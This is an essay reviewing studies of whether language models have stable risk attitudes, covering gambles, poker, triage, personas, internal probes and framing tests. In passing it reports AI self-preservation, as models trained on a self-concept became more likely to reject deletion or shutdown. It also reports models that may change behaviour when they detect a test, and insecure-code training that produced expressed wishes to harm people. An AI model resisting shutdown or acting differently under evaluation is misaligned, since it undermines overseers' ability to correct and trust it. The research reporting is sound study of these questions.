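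The models may be carrying over a rating habit from task to task rather than a risk attitude. Suppose two models would treat every patient identically, but one rates a moderately ill patient at 40 and the other at 60. The first model will look more cautious at any given rating, because its 40 describes a sicker patient. A model that habitually gives low ratings would therefore look cautious in all three tasks. The drone task has a further problem. The model rates the danger after the flight, when it can see how many times it hit a wall, so a reckless flight could itself raise the rating.

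The ranking is also only relative. It lets us predict that GPT-5.2 will take more risk than Sonnet 4.5 in a new task, but not how much risk either will take. The order of the models' slopes changed across tasks, so a model's sensitivity to danger in triage is a poor predictor of its sensitivity in investment.

### Where the differences might come from

The human participants ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the models fell within a narrow range. Sun and colleagues suspect that post-training pulls models toward the middle by averaging the preferences of many people. Their experiment did not compare models before and after post-training, but a later study by some of the same researchers apparently did. According to the University of Florida's *AI with attitude?*, published in October 2026, Eric Jing Du's team found significant differences between models before and after training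 on human feedback. Du also said that the models varied about as much as people do, which is hard to reconcile with the narrow range in the earlier paper.

*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), a study of 50 models, reports that training a model to be harmless, helpful and honest made it more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The caution persisted when prompts encouraged risk-taking.

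These results support the disposition reading. The leading companies presumably train on much of the same public text, so if models only reproduced what people write about risk, we might expect them to make similar choices. Post-training could explain why their choices differ. That would be compatible with the imitation reading, since the feedback used in post-training also comes from people, but imitation would then have to mean more than continuing the training text.

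### Styles of play in poker

Poker can test risk attitudes over thousands of decisions with no stated odds. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em, first against copies of themselves and then against each other. They recorded how often each model chose to put chips into the pot before the shared cards appeared, and how often it raised at that stage. Each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands in each setting.

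GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands and raised in about 21% when playing against copies of itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered 18–23% and raised in 6–15%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell in between. The differences between models were larger than the variation between sessions.

At mixed tables, four of the six models showed no significant change in either measure. GPT-5.4, already the most active, entered and raised more often, and Gemini, already the most selective, did both less often. The shift could be a sensible response to the other players, since playing more hands is profitable when opponents fold a lot. GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands at the mixed tables, compared with 8% for Gemini.

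Rong and colleagues also raised the stakes by increasing the big blind, a forced bet, from 10 to 200 chips while each player still started with 1,000. Claude entered fewer hands and raised less, and GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising. Gemini hardly changed its play, either in this test or when it alone started with fewer chips. Rong and colleagues point out that a model can look stable either because it has a well-judged policy or because it ignores risks that should matter.

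However, a player who enters many hands doesn't necessarily like risk. They may enter 45% of hands because they enjoy gambling or because they overrate a pair of sevens. Rong and colleagues did not ask the models how likely they thought they were to win, so the poker results can't separate the models' beliefs about their chances from their attitudes to risk, which the triage task is meant to do.

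The two studies used models from five of the same companies, so we can make a rough comparison, although the versions differ slightly and no one would expect triage and poker to match perfectly. OpenAI's model takes more risk than the other four in both studies. But Google's goes from the middle of the five in Sun and colleagues' tasks to the most cautious at poker, while Anthropic's Claude goes from the most cautious to the second most active. Claude's caution in the first set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to how it plays poker.

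### The calculation explanation

Mikaelson and colleagues offer the strongest rival explanation for choices between gambles with stated odds. They argue that newer models choose consistently because they calculate each option's expected value and pick the option with the higher one. If so, their consistency on these gambles is a result of arithmetic and isn't evidence of a stable attitude to risk.

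In their basic test, the model chooses between the gamble described earlier (an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing) and a sure amount, which they vary. They fit an S-shaped curve to the share of runs in which the model takes each sure amount. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%.

Mikaelson and colleagues tried this on 15 OpenAI models from five generations, in up to three sizes each. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1, which was risk-averse, to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49, the risk-neutral value, for GPT-5.6. It rose less steadily among the smaller models. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 had a certainty equivalent of 7.06, well below that of its oldest predecessor, but by GPT-5.6 every size was within half a token of neutral. Over the same generations, the models also became less sensitive to irrelevant changes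 in the question, with some exceptions among the smaller ones.

Mikaelson and colleagues varied the prompt much more in their tests of four leading models. They wrote 37 structural variants, which change the style or layout but not the information. One gives the odds as "5 in 10 times", another puts the options in a table, and others imitate a legal contract, a sports commentary or a detective novel. The 31 semantic variants each add a sentence, such as "My poker group will see your answer" or a fact about the widening of the Atlantic Ocean. The researchers also reversed the options, changed the answer format, and offered the sure amounts all together or one at a time.

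The table gives the spread in each model's certainty equivalent, in tokens. The first row is a standard deviation, and the others are the largest difference between versions of the prompt. A higher number means less stability.

| What varies | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt again) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Structural variants | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
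| Semantic variants | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format of the answer | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

Opus 5 is therefore the least stable of the four on every measure. One sentence in the paper calls it substantially more stable than the others, but this must be a slip, since these figures measure spread.

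The zeros are impressive, but they come with a small caveat. For the structural and semantic variants, Mikaelson and colleagues report the spread after excluding the most extreme fifth of the results. Two of the 31 semantic variants tell the model that most people choose the sure amount, or that most people choose the gamble. Yechiam and Tarabeih's studies suggest that such a sentence could strongly affect the model's choices, in which case the reported spread might exclude its effect.

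One reason to think that calculation explains the stability is that the older OpenAI models were closer to risk-neutral when calculation was easier, whereas a preference for safety shouldn't depend on how easy the calculation is. The models came closer when they could write out their reasoning than when they had to answer at once, and closer when they saw all the sure amounts together rather than one by one.

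*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) also supports this case. It compares models that reason before answering with ordinary conversational models. The reasoning models came closer to rational choice and, unlike the conversational models, didn't respond to the order of the options or to whether outcomes were worded as gains or losses. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a key cause of the difference.

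### When models depart from expected value

If calculation alone determined a model's choices, a model that is risk-neutral about 10 tokens should also be risk-neutral about $10 million. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble had an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its expected value. The prompt included the expected value, so the models did not have to calculate it.

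GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at stakes of $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the expected value to avoid the gamble. Over the same range, the share that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 would give up rose from about 5% to 15%, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 10% to 24%. At the higher stakes, Sonnet 5 would take a sure $7.6 million over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Two less advanced open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at all stakes.

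A person would have good reason to grow more cautious, because the first $5 million would change most lives more than the next $10 million. A model's reason is less obvious when the money is imaginary and the prompt gives the model no use for it. These models don't generally maximize expected dollars, even though three of the four that show the pattern most strongly are from the newest generation, and GPT-5.6 and Gemini hardly changed their choices when Mikaelson and colleagues reworded the token gamble.

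Some models' choices also depend on who receives the winnings. The table gives certainty equivalents for the token gamble when the model chose for itself, for a person or for another AI.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five of the nine models tested chose differently depending on the recipient, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for any other recipient. But the prompt told the models to choose as the recipient would want. Most people dislike risk, so a model could take fewer chances on a person's behalf without disliking risk itself. The caution looks more like knowledge about people, which models get from human text, than a risk attitude of the models' own.

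In another version, Mikaelson and colleagues attached a consequence to the tokens. Depending on the condition, more tokens gave the AI more computing power, steered its future answers more strongly toward helpfulness, or gave a person $10 per token. They don't claim that the models believed any of this. Eight of the nine models still responded, and 18 of the 20 reliable shifts were toward the sure amount. Opus 5's certainty equivalent for itself fell by about half a token in the computing power condition and by about one token in the steering condition. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't shift in any condition.

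### Choices with a story attached

Mikaelson and colleagues then put similar gambles into 13 short stories about topics such as crops, subway construction and an AI's own resources. They had first measured how each model chose between gambles of different sizes and spreads without a story, so that they could separate the effect of the story from the effect of the numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro departed from that baseline in only one story, about a teachers' pension fund. Opus 5 became more cautious in nine.

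Opus 5's largest shift came in a story about its own autonomy. It could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10, an average of 45. In the run that Mikaelson and colleagues quote, it chose the 14, explaining that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake. They count this as risk aversion, but if we believe the explanation, it may not be, because a risk-neutral chooser who wanted less autonomy would also prefer 14 to an average of 45. As with the umbrella, we can't infer a risk attitude from a choice without knowing what the chooser wants.

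The pension story is harder to explain away. A teachers' pension fund could earn a fixed return each year for a decade, or take an even chance of earning 12% or 2% a year instead. In two runs with a fixed return of 5%, Opus 5 calculated that even a fairly cautious investor should value the gamble at about 6.9% a year. It took the gamble in one run but chose the fixed return in the other, because the teachers could not easily absorb a bad decade. The arithmetic was the same in both runs, so it can't explain the different choices.

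Opus 5.5, a newer model, refused every question about tokens for itself. It refused the autonomy question 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the refusals are reactions to wording, and it would be strange for a considered view about autonomy to depend on the order of the options.

### Steady choices without expected value

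If stability comes from calculating expected value, choices that aren't based on expected value should be unstable, and some are. In several stories, a low result meant only a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips. Models that were cautious in these stories often changed their answers when the prompt changed. On a scale where 0 is the gamble's worst result and 1 is its best, the answers in three such cases shifted by 0.15 to 0.24.

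But in stories where a low result triggered a stated disaster, such as a bridge closure or a bank seizure, the models were just as far from maximizing expected value and barely shifted. In three matched cases, the shift was between 0.01 and 0.06.

Suppose a bridge must close if its safety score falls below 50. One repair guarantees a score of 55, and another gives an even chance of 40 or 90. The second repair has the higher average, 65, but a model that avoids any risk of closure will choose the first. It will make the same choice whether the guaranteed score is 52 or 60, and whether the prompt reads like a memo or a fairy tale. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model is stable when the situation gives it one clear rule, such as "take the higher average" or "never let the bridge close". When a prompt mentions only revenue, it gives no rule for choosing between maximizing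 revenue and playing safe, so the model seems to decide anew each time.

This broader explanation seems more plausible to me than calculation alone would be, except that the two are closer than they first appear.

A closed bridge harms a city far more than a few points on a safety score reflect. A model that considered this harm could also choose the first repair by maximizing expected value, but the value it maximized would not be the number in the prompt.

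The models' written reasoning provides similar evidence. Mikaelson and colleagues compared seven newer models with their predecessors and had two other models classify the explanations, including all 13,538 in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value. Most of the older models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these cases and rarely got it wrong, so they were choosing on the basis of the story rather than miscalculating.

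Newer models are more likely to act on the result. Among the choices that followed expected value, the share that models explained without engaging with the story rose in all seven families, from 35% to 93% in OpenAI's. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations may not reflect what produced the choices. If they do, newer models differ from older ones more in what they treat as relevant than in ability, and that sounds rather like a change in disposition.

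### Is a habit of calculating a disposition?

On Stalnaker's or Dennett's account, following a stored rule can count as having a risk attitude, because neither account depends on how a chooser arrives at a choice. An accountant who always works out the average payoff of each option and takes the option with the highest average is risk-neutral, and we can predict what they will do with a new gamble. Using a formula doesn't make the attitude any less theirs. A representationalist might want to know more about what happens inside the model, but could accept a stored rule as part of the answer.

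It is harder to say what the disposition is. A student who picks the gamble on a probability exam shows that they recognize an expected-value question, but they may still keep all their savings in the bank. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers about tokens could likewise show only that it recognizes this kind of question. It becomes more cautious when the sums of money are large, which suggests that its token answers don't reflect a general indifference to risk. Maximizing the stated number when a question looks like an arithmetic problem is a real and useful regularity, but it is narrower than what we normally mean by a risk attitude.

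Calculating skill also can't easily explain why models differ in poker or triage, where nobody tells them the odds. A model may estimate the odds, but it must also decide how much a missed emergency matters compared with a wasted hospital bed, and two models that calculate equally well could decide differently.

If the calculation explanation is right, the steadiest models would be the least humanlike. When a model multiplies the stated amounts by the stated probabilities, it treats both linearly, not along the curves prospect theory uses to describe human choices, so it should show no loss aversion and no special preference for certainty. Most of the newer models also switch from the gamble to the sure amount within a single step as the offer improves, whereas people usually shift gradually.

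However, Mikaelson and colleagues' results can't establish that the biases are gone. The gambles all had even odds, so the results can't show whether a model overweights small probabilities. They also can't show loss aversion in the token gambles, which involved only gains. One humanlike pattern, greater caution at higher stakes, did remain.

Opus 5 may be the model that best fits the everyday sense of having a risk attitude. Its certainty equivalent changes with the wording, the recipient and the story, so one measurement would be a poor predictor of the next. But it was not risk-seeking in any of the 21 situations that made up its overall risk profile. We call people cautious on much the same grounds, without expecting them to name the same price for a gamble every time.

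## The case that the tendency belongs to the character being played

On the third view, a risk attitude belongs to one of the many characters a network can produce. Claude Opus 5 was answering as Claude when it turned down gambles. The same network could also write dialogue for a day trader who has just remortgaged the house, and that character would presumably gamble. On this view, it makes little sense to ask how cautious the network is apart from any character.

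### Role-play and simulators

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how a developer can turn a newly pretrained model into a chatbot with no further training. The developer writes a short description of a helpful assistant, adds some sample conversation, and puts both before the user's input. A plausible continuation has to fit the description, so the chatbot plays the part of the assistant. The user can change the part by steering the conversation, and the training text supplies many others, such as the rejected lover and the rogue AI of science fiction.

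Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot is more like an improviser who hasn't settled on a character than an actor who studies a scripted part in advance. Following the online writer janus, they describe the model as a simulator that keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation goes on. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot that agrees to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones without having picked an object. If the user gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well.

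A risk attitude could be like that object. When a model chooses between a gamble and a sure sum, a cautious character might answer on one run and a bold one on the next. But as the sure amount rises, most of the newer models described in the previous section switch from the gamble within a single step, whereas answers from a mix of characters should shift gradually. However, Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models before post-training, which may leave only one likely character. Perhaps, instead, several characters remain likely but all make the same calculation.

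They conclude that the simulator has no preferences or goals of its own, and that a chatbot is role-play "all the way down". This goes further than the argument requires. An improviser who can play anyone might still make every character a little anxious, and we would call that the improviser's own tendency. A network could similarly have a tendency that makes all its characters more cautious, or all of them bolder.

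### What "I" refers to

Philosophers have also asked what a model refers to when it writes "I". Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider several candidates, including the trained network, the hardware it runs on, and the network as it runs in a single conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to the thread of a conversation. These have "quasi-desires", which resemble desires but don't require a conscious mind. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the network as a whole partly because its behavior varies so much between contexts.

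Jonathan Birch doubts that even one conversation contains a lasting subject, because he thinks only the transcript and the unchanged network connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also draws on stored results from processing the earlier words. In Llama 3 70B, these results give the 101st word or piece of a word 64,000 links to the previous 100. They think this makes a single conversation a strong candidate for such a subject, but they also propose two candidates that tie the mind to a persona.

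What counts as a model's risk attitude depends on what "I" refers to when the model speaks. If "I" refers to a conversation, an attitude could last only as long as that conversation and still belong to the chooser. If it refers to the network, caution should appear when the network plays a day trader as well as when it plays Claude. If it refers to a persona, Claude should choose in much the same way across conversations, while the day trader may choose differently. The persona is probably closest to what people mean when they call Claude cautious.

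Training may partly settle the matter. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) describes an experiment in which five open models were taught different accounts of what they were. One version learned that it was its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and another learned that it was the running process. The 1,200 training dialogues for each account described what the model was and when it would cease to exist, but didn't mention preferences or actions. Even so, models trained on the weights account became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete their weights, and those trained on the process account became 52 points more likely to reject ending the process.

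Across all five accounts, the models usually became less protective of things outside their self-description (14 of 20 changes were decreases). When an identical copy would carry on, models trained on the weights account approved their own shutdown 74% of the time, compared with 47% for the untrained models. None of these choices involved gambles, but they show that describing a character can change choices the description never mentions. On the third view, personas would affect risk-taking in the same way.

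### Rich, middle-income and poor gamblers

In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play simulated slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. Each round, the model either stopped or placed a bet without knowing the odds, and a win paid double the bet. One machine paid out half the time and another 35% of the time. On the third machine, the chance of winning started at 40% and rose by five points after each loss, up to 80%. Each character played 50 sessions of up to 50 rounds on each machine.

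| Character | Starting balance | Goal in the prompt | Mean rounds | Mean bet | Mean stated risk (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.1 | $9.64 | 17.5 |
| Middle-income | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.8 | $22.48 | 40.2 |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.4 | $6.74 | 63.4 |

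The characters differ even more than the averages suggest. Deciding to stop counts as a round, so a session can last one round without a bet. The published totals imply that the rich character placed only 16 bets in 150 sessions, of about $100 each, and that the poor character chose to stop only about five times. The poor character's other sessions ended at the 50-round limit or, presumably, when it ran out of money.

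Dubedy attributes the pattern to prospect theory, under which people take more risks when they see themselves as losing. But the poor character begins with $50 and hasn't lost anything. It is only "losing" if it compares itself with someone better off, which the theory doesn't require.

A simpler explanation is that the characters are following the goals in their prompts. A slot machine with unknown odds is clearly an unnecessary risk, so a rich character who follows instructions will walk away, while the poor character is instructed to take risks. Dubedy replies that the prompt didn't ask for sessions 34 times as long. It didn't, but instructions often have effects that they don't spell out. If you ask someone to clean the kitchen thoroughly and they move the fridge, they moved it because of your request, even though you never mentioned the fridge.

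The experiment always changed the goal, the social class and the starting balance together. Swapping the goals would have helped to separate the effect of the instructions from that of the character. If a rich gambler told to take calculated risks played for 37 rounds, and a poor one told to preserve wealth left at once, the goal would explain most of the gap.

Obedience may not explain everything, because the risks were supposed to be "calculated". On the 35% machine, each dollar bet loses 30 cents on average (0.35 × $2 − $1), so someone who worked this out would stop. Yet the model rated that machine almost as fair as the one with even odds, at 54 out of 100 compared with 60. The poor character's stated risk also hardly changed between early and late rounds. Dubedy considers whether the model was filling in a stereotype of poor people, and accepts that these data can't easily distinguish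 this from a learned version of prospect theory.

The stated risk scores don't match the bets in any simple way. The poor character reported the highest risk and placed the smallest bets in dollars, but the largest as a share of its starting balance (13.5% on average, compared with 4.5% for the middle-income character). Within the poor character's own sessions, higher risk scores went with smaller bets (a correlation of −0.41). A gambler who thinks a machine is riskier has good reason to bet less on it, so this need not be the internal inconsistency Dubedy takes it to be. A shrinking balance could also both raise the score and lower the bet.

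The model's labels are harder to reconcile. On the 35% machine, the poor character described its mood as cautious and its strategy as risk-seeking in the same round 302 times. A character's description of its own attitude is therefore a poor substitute for observing its bets.

### Changing the personality without mentioning risk

A fairer test would change the character and leave risk out of the prompt. Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, using the Big Five personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They put a string of adjectives before the task and varied their strength. In the preprint, a description of low conscientiousness begins "I'm very unsure, very messy, very irresponsible".

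The model then named its certainty equivalent for each of 56 gambles. Hartley and colleagues fitted the answers to a later version of prospect theory, in which the value of an outcome x is

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

If α is 1, each extra dollar won adds the same value. If α is below 1, each extra dollar adds less than the one before, which makes the chooser cautious about gains. If α is above 1, the chooser seeks risk. The effect reverses for losses, so a β below 1 makes the chooser more willing to gamble.

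With no personality description, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and two Gemini 1.5 models were close to risk-neutral. Hartley and colleagues then varied openness, the trait an earlier meta-analysis had found most closely related to risk-taking in people. In the table, a positive correlation means that a model took more risks over gains as the described character became more open.

| Model | Correlation between openness and α |
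|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.41 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 (not significant) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.06 (not significant) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.17 (not significant) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.51 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet followed the human pattern. Both Gemini models showed the opposite pattern after reading the same adjectives, which is a problem for the third view in its simplest form. If a risk attitude belonged entirely to the character, the same character should have the same attitude in any competent model. A defender can say that the models represent open people differently. That may be right, but then we can't predict the character's choices without knowing which model is playing it.

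GPT-4 Turbo seems to have responded to the adjectives more than to any person they described. It matched the human pattern when only the strength of the adjectives changed, but not when words such as "socially conservative" were replaced with their opposites.

In GPT-4o, none of the other four traits had a reliable effect on α or β, although studies of people link several of them to risk-taking. Personality descriptions that don't mention risk therefore seem to have a fairly weak effect on a model's choices. This makes it more likely that the goals in Dubedy's prompts caused much of the effect in that study, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

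### Looking for preferences inside the network

Choices alone can't show whether two characters share any internal mechanisms. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They repeatedly asked each model to choose which of two tasks it would do, from a set of 6,000 that included math problems, everyday requests and harmful requests. They used its choices to score how much it favored each task, then trained a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, to predict those scores. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

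Gilg and colleagues trained the probe only on the default assistant, then applied it to Gemma playing other characters, including a mathematician, a strategist who craves influence and an evil character. The evil character's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so if the probe tracked only the assistant's preferences, its predictions should have had a slight negative correlation with the evil character's. The correlation was instead positive, though weak, at +0.24. In all 42 pairings of one character's probe with another character, the probe predicted preferences better than the similarity between the two characters' preferences would suggest.

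Gilg and colleagues also used the probe to change Gemma's choices. As the model read one task, they strengthened the pattern the probe had found, and as it read the other, they weakened that pattern. Across the six characters other than the assistant, this could move the chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95%. The characters seem to share part of a mechanism for marking a task as preferred, but to differ in which tasks it marks.

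Gilg and colleagues report two pieces of evidence against the explanation that the probe had simply found a signal for obeying the persona prompt. Boosting a helpful task made the evil character choose it, against its instructions, and the probe had been trained on a model with no persona prompt. They don't claim to have excluded every explanation that involves following instructions.

Transfer between characters was incomplete, and each probe's predictions were skewed towards the character it was trained on. In a version of Qwen finetuned to be a sadist, probes essentially did not transfer between the sadist and the assistant in either direction. Using the probe to change Qwen's choices didn't work as it had in Gemma. A probe did transfer to finetuned characters in a smaller Llama model, so the difference isn't simply between prompted and trained characters. Gilg and colleagues suggest that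 characters' preferences may be more separate in larger models.

They also found no clear sign that one underlying set of preferences influenced all the characters. This counts somewhat against the network having preferences of its own, but the choices were between tasks and didn't involve gambles. Characters who disagree about which rewards are worth having could still treat uncertain rewards in the same way.

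### Acting on instruction

A cautious accountant who is asked to play a reckless gambler at a charity casino night can stake every chip on one spin and still be a cautious person. Likewise, a model that gambles when prompted to play a gambler shows that it can follow the instruction and knows something about gamblers. Opus 5's caution on a person's behalf may similarly reflect knowledge of people. A model's sensitivity to personas does rule out a risk attitude that no instruction could override, but people don't have such an attitude either.

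We could learn about the accountant by looking at what they do when nobody gives them a part, how much persuasion it takes to change this, and whether they go back to their old habits afterwards. The same questions apply to a model's default character. Hartley and colleagues found that the default was close to risk-neutral for gambles in most of their models. Gilg and colleagues found that adding the bland prompt "You are a helpful assistant" hardly changed Gemma's preferences between tasks, which correlated at 0.975 with its preferences under no persona prompt. This suggests that Gemma's default character is at least well enough defined to study.

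It is less clear how easily a prompt displaces the default. Dubedy's characters behaved very differently from one another, but the experiment had no condition without a character, so we can't tell which moved furthest from GPT-4.1's usual behavior. Ouyang and colleagues reported that caution from ethical training persisted when prompts encouraged risk. Such persistence could mean that the model has a strong disposition, or that it is bad at playing bold characters.

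The hardest part to test properly is whether the default returns. The model's usual choices will come back in a new conversation without the persona prompt because the network is unchanged, so their return there tells us nothing about how strong they are. A more informative test would stay in the same conversation. A researcher could have the model play a reckless gambler for twenty rounds, then tell it to drop the part and choose for itself. The reckless bets would still be in the text, and a model that was only continuing the pattern would keep making them. If it went back to its usual certainty equivalent instead, it would have something more like the accountant's habits. Neither Dubedy nor Hartley and colleagues tried this. The forum post *Persona cartography charting language model personality* expresses the hope that studying character will help to separate "sticky or hardened values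 from roleplay", and such a test could do so for risk.

### The default assistant is also a character

The default assistant is itself a character that developers have refined through training, though these tests treat it as the model's real self, like the accountant at home. More training can change that character in surprising ways. Marks and colleagues point to experiments in which models trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people. They reason that someone who slips security flaws into a customer's code is probably malicious, so the training makes the assistant more like a malicious person. If the prompts in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it no longer suggests malice, and the wider change doesn't occur. By the same logic, training an assistant to recommend speculative shares might also make it more willing to take risks in decisions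 about surgery.

This objection weakens the claim that a risk attitude belongs to the network, but it weakens the disposition reading less. A character set by the prompt lasts only while the prompt is in force, but one set by training appears in every ordinary conversation until someone retrains the model, which is long enough for past choices to predict new ones.

There could still be an agent behind the assistant. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network may be an alien creature, a "shoggoth", that plays the assistant for purposes of its own, or may be more like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no purposes. They don't claim to know which is closer to the truth. They also ask whether further reinforcement learning will make models less like characters.

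Like the anxious improviser, a network could influence its characters' choices without being a shoggoth. The personality experiments give a hint of this. Hartley and colleagues could not make GPT-4o risk-seeking about gains, however open they made its character, while Claude 3 Sonnet went from risk-averse to risk-seeking as its character became more open. Both models were given the same descriptions, so something other than the descriptions must have limited GPT-4o's risk-seeking.

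## Whether the biases survive rewording and disguise

The 1981 disease problem is a poor test of framing effects in language models because it is the best-known one. A model could repeat the students' answers or a textbook's correction of them, and neither would show how it chooses when it has no memorized answer to rely on.

The problem itself is simple. Chandramouli and Gernand gave their models this version of it:

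| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people saved for certain | 1-in-3 chance that all 600 are saved, otherwise no one |
| Loss | 400 people die for certain | 1-in-3 chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 die |

If 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die, so the two sure options have the same result. The two gambles are also the same, with a 1/3 chance that everyone lives and a 2/3 chance that everyone dies. On average the gamble saves 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200 people, as many as the sure option. Someone who cares only about how many people live can reasonably choose either plan, but they should choose the same one under both wordings.

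"200 people saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will live. On that reading, the sure option is better under the gain wording, and switching choices when the wording changes is not a mistake. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that the two versions may not read as exact complements.

### Naming the experiment

Bose's benchmark, PsyAgentBench, runs each problem in the named and blind conditions, with either textbook or invented content. The invented version of the framing problem replaces the disease with fictional logistics failures. Bose tests each combination with no persona, with a one-sentence description of someone who is "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly", and with a one-sentence description of someone "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others".

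Bose ran the framing test on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The table shows the share of answers that were the sure option when outcomes were framed as gains, minus the share when they were framed as losses. The students in the 1981 study would score 0.50.

| Content | Prompt | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Blind | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.037 |
| Textbook | Named | 0.619 | 0.562 | −0.319 |
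| Invented | Blind | 0.019 | 0.037 | −0.144 |
| Invented | Named | 0.787 | 0.537 | −0.456 |

When the prompt gave no persona and didn't name the experiment, the model chose the sure option almost every time under both the gain and loss wordings. When the prompt named the experiment, it chose the sure option on the textbook story in 99.4% of answers under the gain wording and 37.5% under the loss wording.

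The blind result doesn't prove that the model has no framing effect of its own, because a model that nearly always chooses the sure option has little room to show one. Jev's nearly constant choices, for example, hid a large shift in its probabilities. The disagreeable persona provides a partial check. In the blind condition, it lowered the share of sure choices to about half under both wordings, which left plenty of room for a gap, but the gap on the textbook story was still only 0.037. So the model's usual preference for the sure option probably isn't hiding a large effect, unless the persona sentence made it choose more or less at random.

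### Recall or a learned script?

The effect was stronger on an invented story than on the textbook one. Recalling the result of the 1981 experiment should have produced the opposite pattern, so Bose rules out recall of that one statistic. The model's percentages on the textbook story were also not very close to the students' (99% and 38%, compared with 72% and 22%).

One of Bose's other experiments shows what recall of a specific task might look like. In Asch's conformity study, people had to say which line matched another in length after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and about a third of the participants went along with the actors. When the prompt named the study and gave Llama 3.3 70B the agreeable persona, that model went along with the group in 46% of trials with lines but only 4% with invented symbols. (The Llama models also made more mistakes on the symbols when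 they answered alone, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

The framing results don't rule out what Bose calls a paradigm script, a general idea of how such an experiment is supposed to turn out. A student who has forgotten the percentages may still remember that people play safe with gains and gamble with losses. The student could act out that pattern in a story about lost cargo as easily as in one about a disease, and perhaps more freely, with no half-remembered figure to match. The results also fit the possibility that the model detects it is being tested and changes its behavior in response, or that the words in the label are themselves a hint.

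Bose proposes a wrong-label test but has not run it. A researcher could tell the model it is in a study of anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on people's estimates, and then give it the disease problem. If the framing effect disappeared, the label would have been producing it. If the effect persisted, the model might be identifying the experiment from its structure, although the blind results make that less likely.

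A script can't fully explain the biases, because naming an experiment did not always produce the famous result. Whether or not the prompt named the study, gpt-oss-120B ignored the anchor on general-knowledge questions and showed no sunk-cost effect. But when Bose named Asch's study, the same model went from never conforming to giving the group's wrong answer in 83% of the line trials. In some of those answers it stated the right length before overriding it, which counts against the idea that the model follows the script only when it has no clear answer, as may happen in the disease problem, where neither plan is better. The two Llama models hardly conformed with or without the name, as long as they had no persona.

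The persona reversal is easier to explain with a script than without one, because a chooser has to know an experiment's expected result to defy it. With the disagreeable persona, the textbook effect went from 0.037 in the blind condition to −0.319 in the named one, which is consistent with such defiance. This explanation doesn't cover the smaller reversal on the invented story, which appeared even without the name. The persona sentence also mentions disagreeing with others, so Bose treats the reversal as the effect of an instruction and not as evidence about a disagreeable character.

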